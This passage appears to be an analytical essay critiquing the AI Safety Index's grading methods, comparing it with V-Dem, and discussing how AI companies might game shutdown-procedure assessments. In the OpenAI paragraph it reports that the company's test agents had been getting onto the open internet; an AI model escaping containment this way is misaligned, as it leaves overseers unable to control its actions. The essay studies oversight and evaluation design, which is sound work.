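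The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades by domain, although not every expert graded every domain. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted the grades to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

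| | V-Dem | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| What experts score | Narrow questions | Whole domains, each with 4 to 10 indicators |
| Coders' names | Secret | Public |
| Individual scores | Public | Secret |
| Differences in strictness | A model adjusts for them | Grading scales set absolute standards, and a plain average combines the grades |
| Uncertainty | A range for every estimate | No published range |

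Because the individual grades are secret, a reader cannot tell whether a C came from experts who all gave a C or from a mixture of As and Fs. Different experts graded different domains, so comparisons between domains are also doubtful. Existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks, had the worst grades, with no company above a D+. The companies may well deserve those grades, but they could also partly reflect stricter experts in that domain. Comparisons between companies are safer if the same experts graded every company.

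The domains also combine different activities in one grade. The existential safety grade covers a company's controls on its own systems, its published research and its support for outside researchers, so a company could improve its grade by funding research without making any system easier to stop.

The panel is well qualified, and the Institute chose people without conflicts of interest. But one member initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and another leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute also counts whether companies endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A sceptic could object that this rewards companies for agreeing with people who worry about AI risk. The Institute publishes the evidence it gave to the panel, so sceptics could recruit a second panel to grade the same evidence and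 compare the results.

The Institute acknowledges that it depends on what companies disclose. It cannot verify their claims, has to assume that official reports are true, and finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety. xAI's grade fell from D to F in the same edition for which the company, for the first time since the index's first edition, did not submit the survey. The Institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the lower grade may be fair, but missing information could explain some of the fall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

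OpenAI led the risk assessment domain, where the report praised its broad tests and use of outside testers. But when the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, the public did not yet know that OpenAI's test agents had been getting onto the open internet. The grade was not necessarily wrong, since the domain covers how thoroughly companies test their models, not how securely they contain them. Still, even seven excellent experts could not have scored OpenAI's control over those agents, because they did not have the relevant facts.

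Outside graders can better judge who has authority. The report finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' approval, and it recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A coder could use both points to score the decision step, although neither shows what would happen in an emergency.

### Stop procedures that exist only on paper

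The Institute publishes its grades partly to create "reputational pressure" on companies. This pressure can lead a company to improve its control or just its documents, which usually takes less work.

Many autocrats hold elections that they cannot lose, and Lindberg and Medzihorsky note that even North Korea has an elected legislature with the formal power to hold the government to account. An AI company could similarly appoint a shutdown officer, write a detailed procedure and provide a contact number without intending to stop any profitable activity. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause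 on their own if they approached certain dangers. Coders who had given those pledges full credit would have recorded a form of control that the companies could withdraw.

Giving high scores only for tested stops removes much of the reward for procedures that exist only on paper, but organisations can also prepare for tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and pollute less during them. An AI company could keep a well-rehearsed team and an easily halted system ready for inspectors. Knutsen and colleagues describe a similar problem with tests for fraud based on the digits of election results. Once researchers publish the patterns they look for, officials who cheat can avoid producing them.

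Coders should therefore publish their standards but not the details of the next test. Inspectors could choose the system, the day and the manager at random, and change the scenario from year to year. This would make cheating harder, but it would also make results harder to compare across years. Repeating a few drills unchanged while varying the rest would be a reasonable compromise.

A company can also protect its reputation by refusing to take part. Suppose five companies answer an index's questions and deserve an average score of 2.4 for stopping their systems, while four refuse and deserve an average of 0.8. If the index-maker leaves out the four, the industry's average is 2.4 instead of about 1.7. Missing data created a similar bias in the backsliding dispute, because countries that were getting worse were more likely to drop out.

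Scoring every refusal as 0 would encourage companies to answer, but it would confuse secrecy with lack of control. A wide range, perhaps from 0 to 3, with a note that the company declined to narrow it, would be more accurate. Journalists might still prefer to report on companies that admitted to failures, so a company that published a detailed account of its failures, as OpenAI did, could look worse than a rival that had a similar incident and said nothing.
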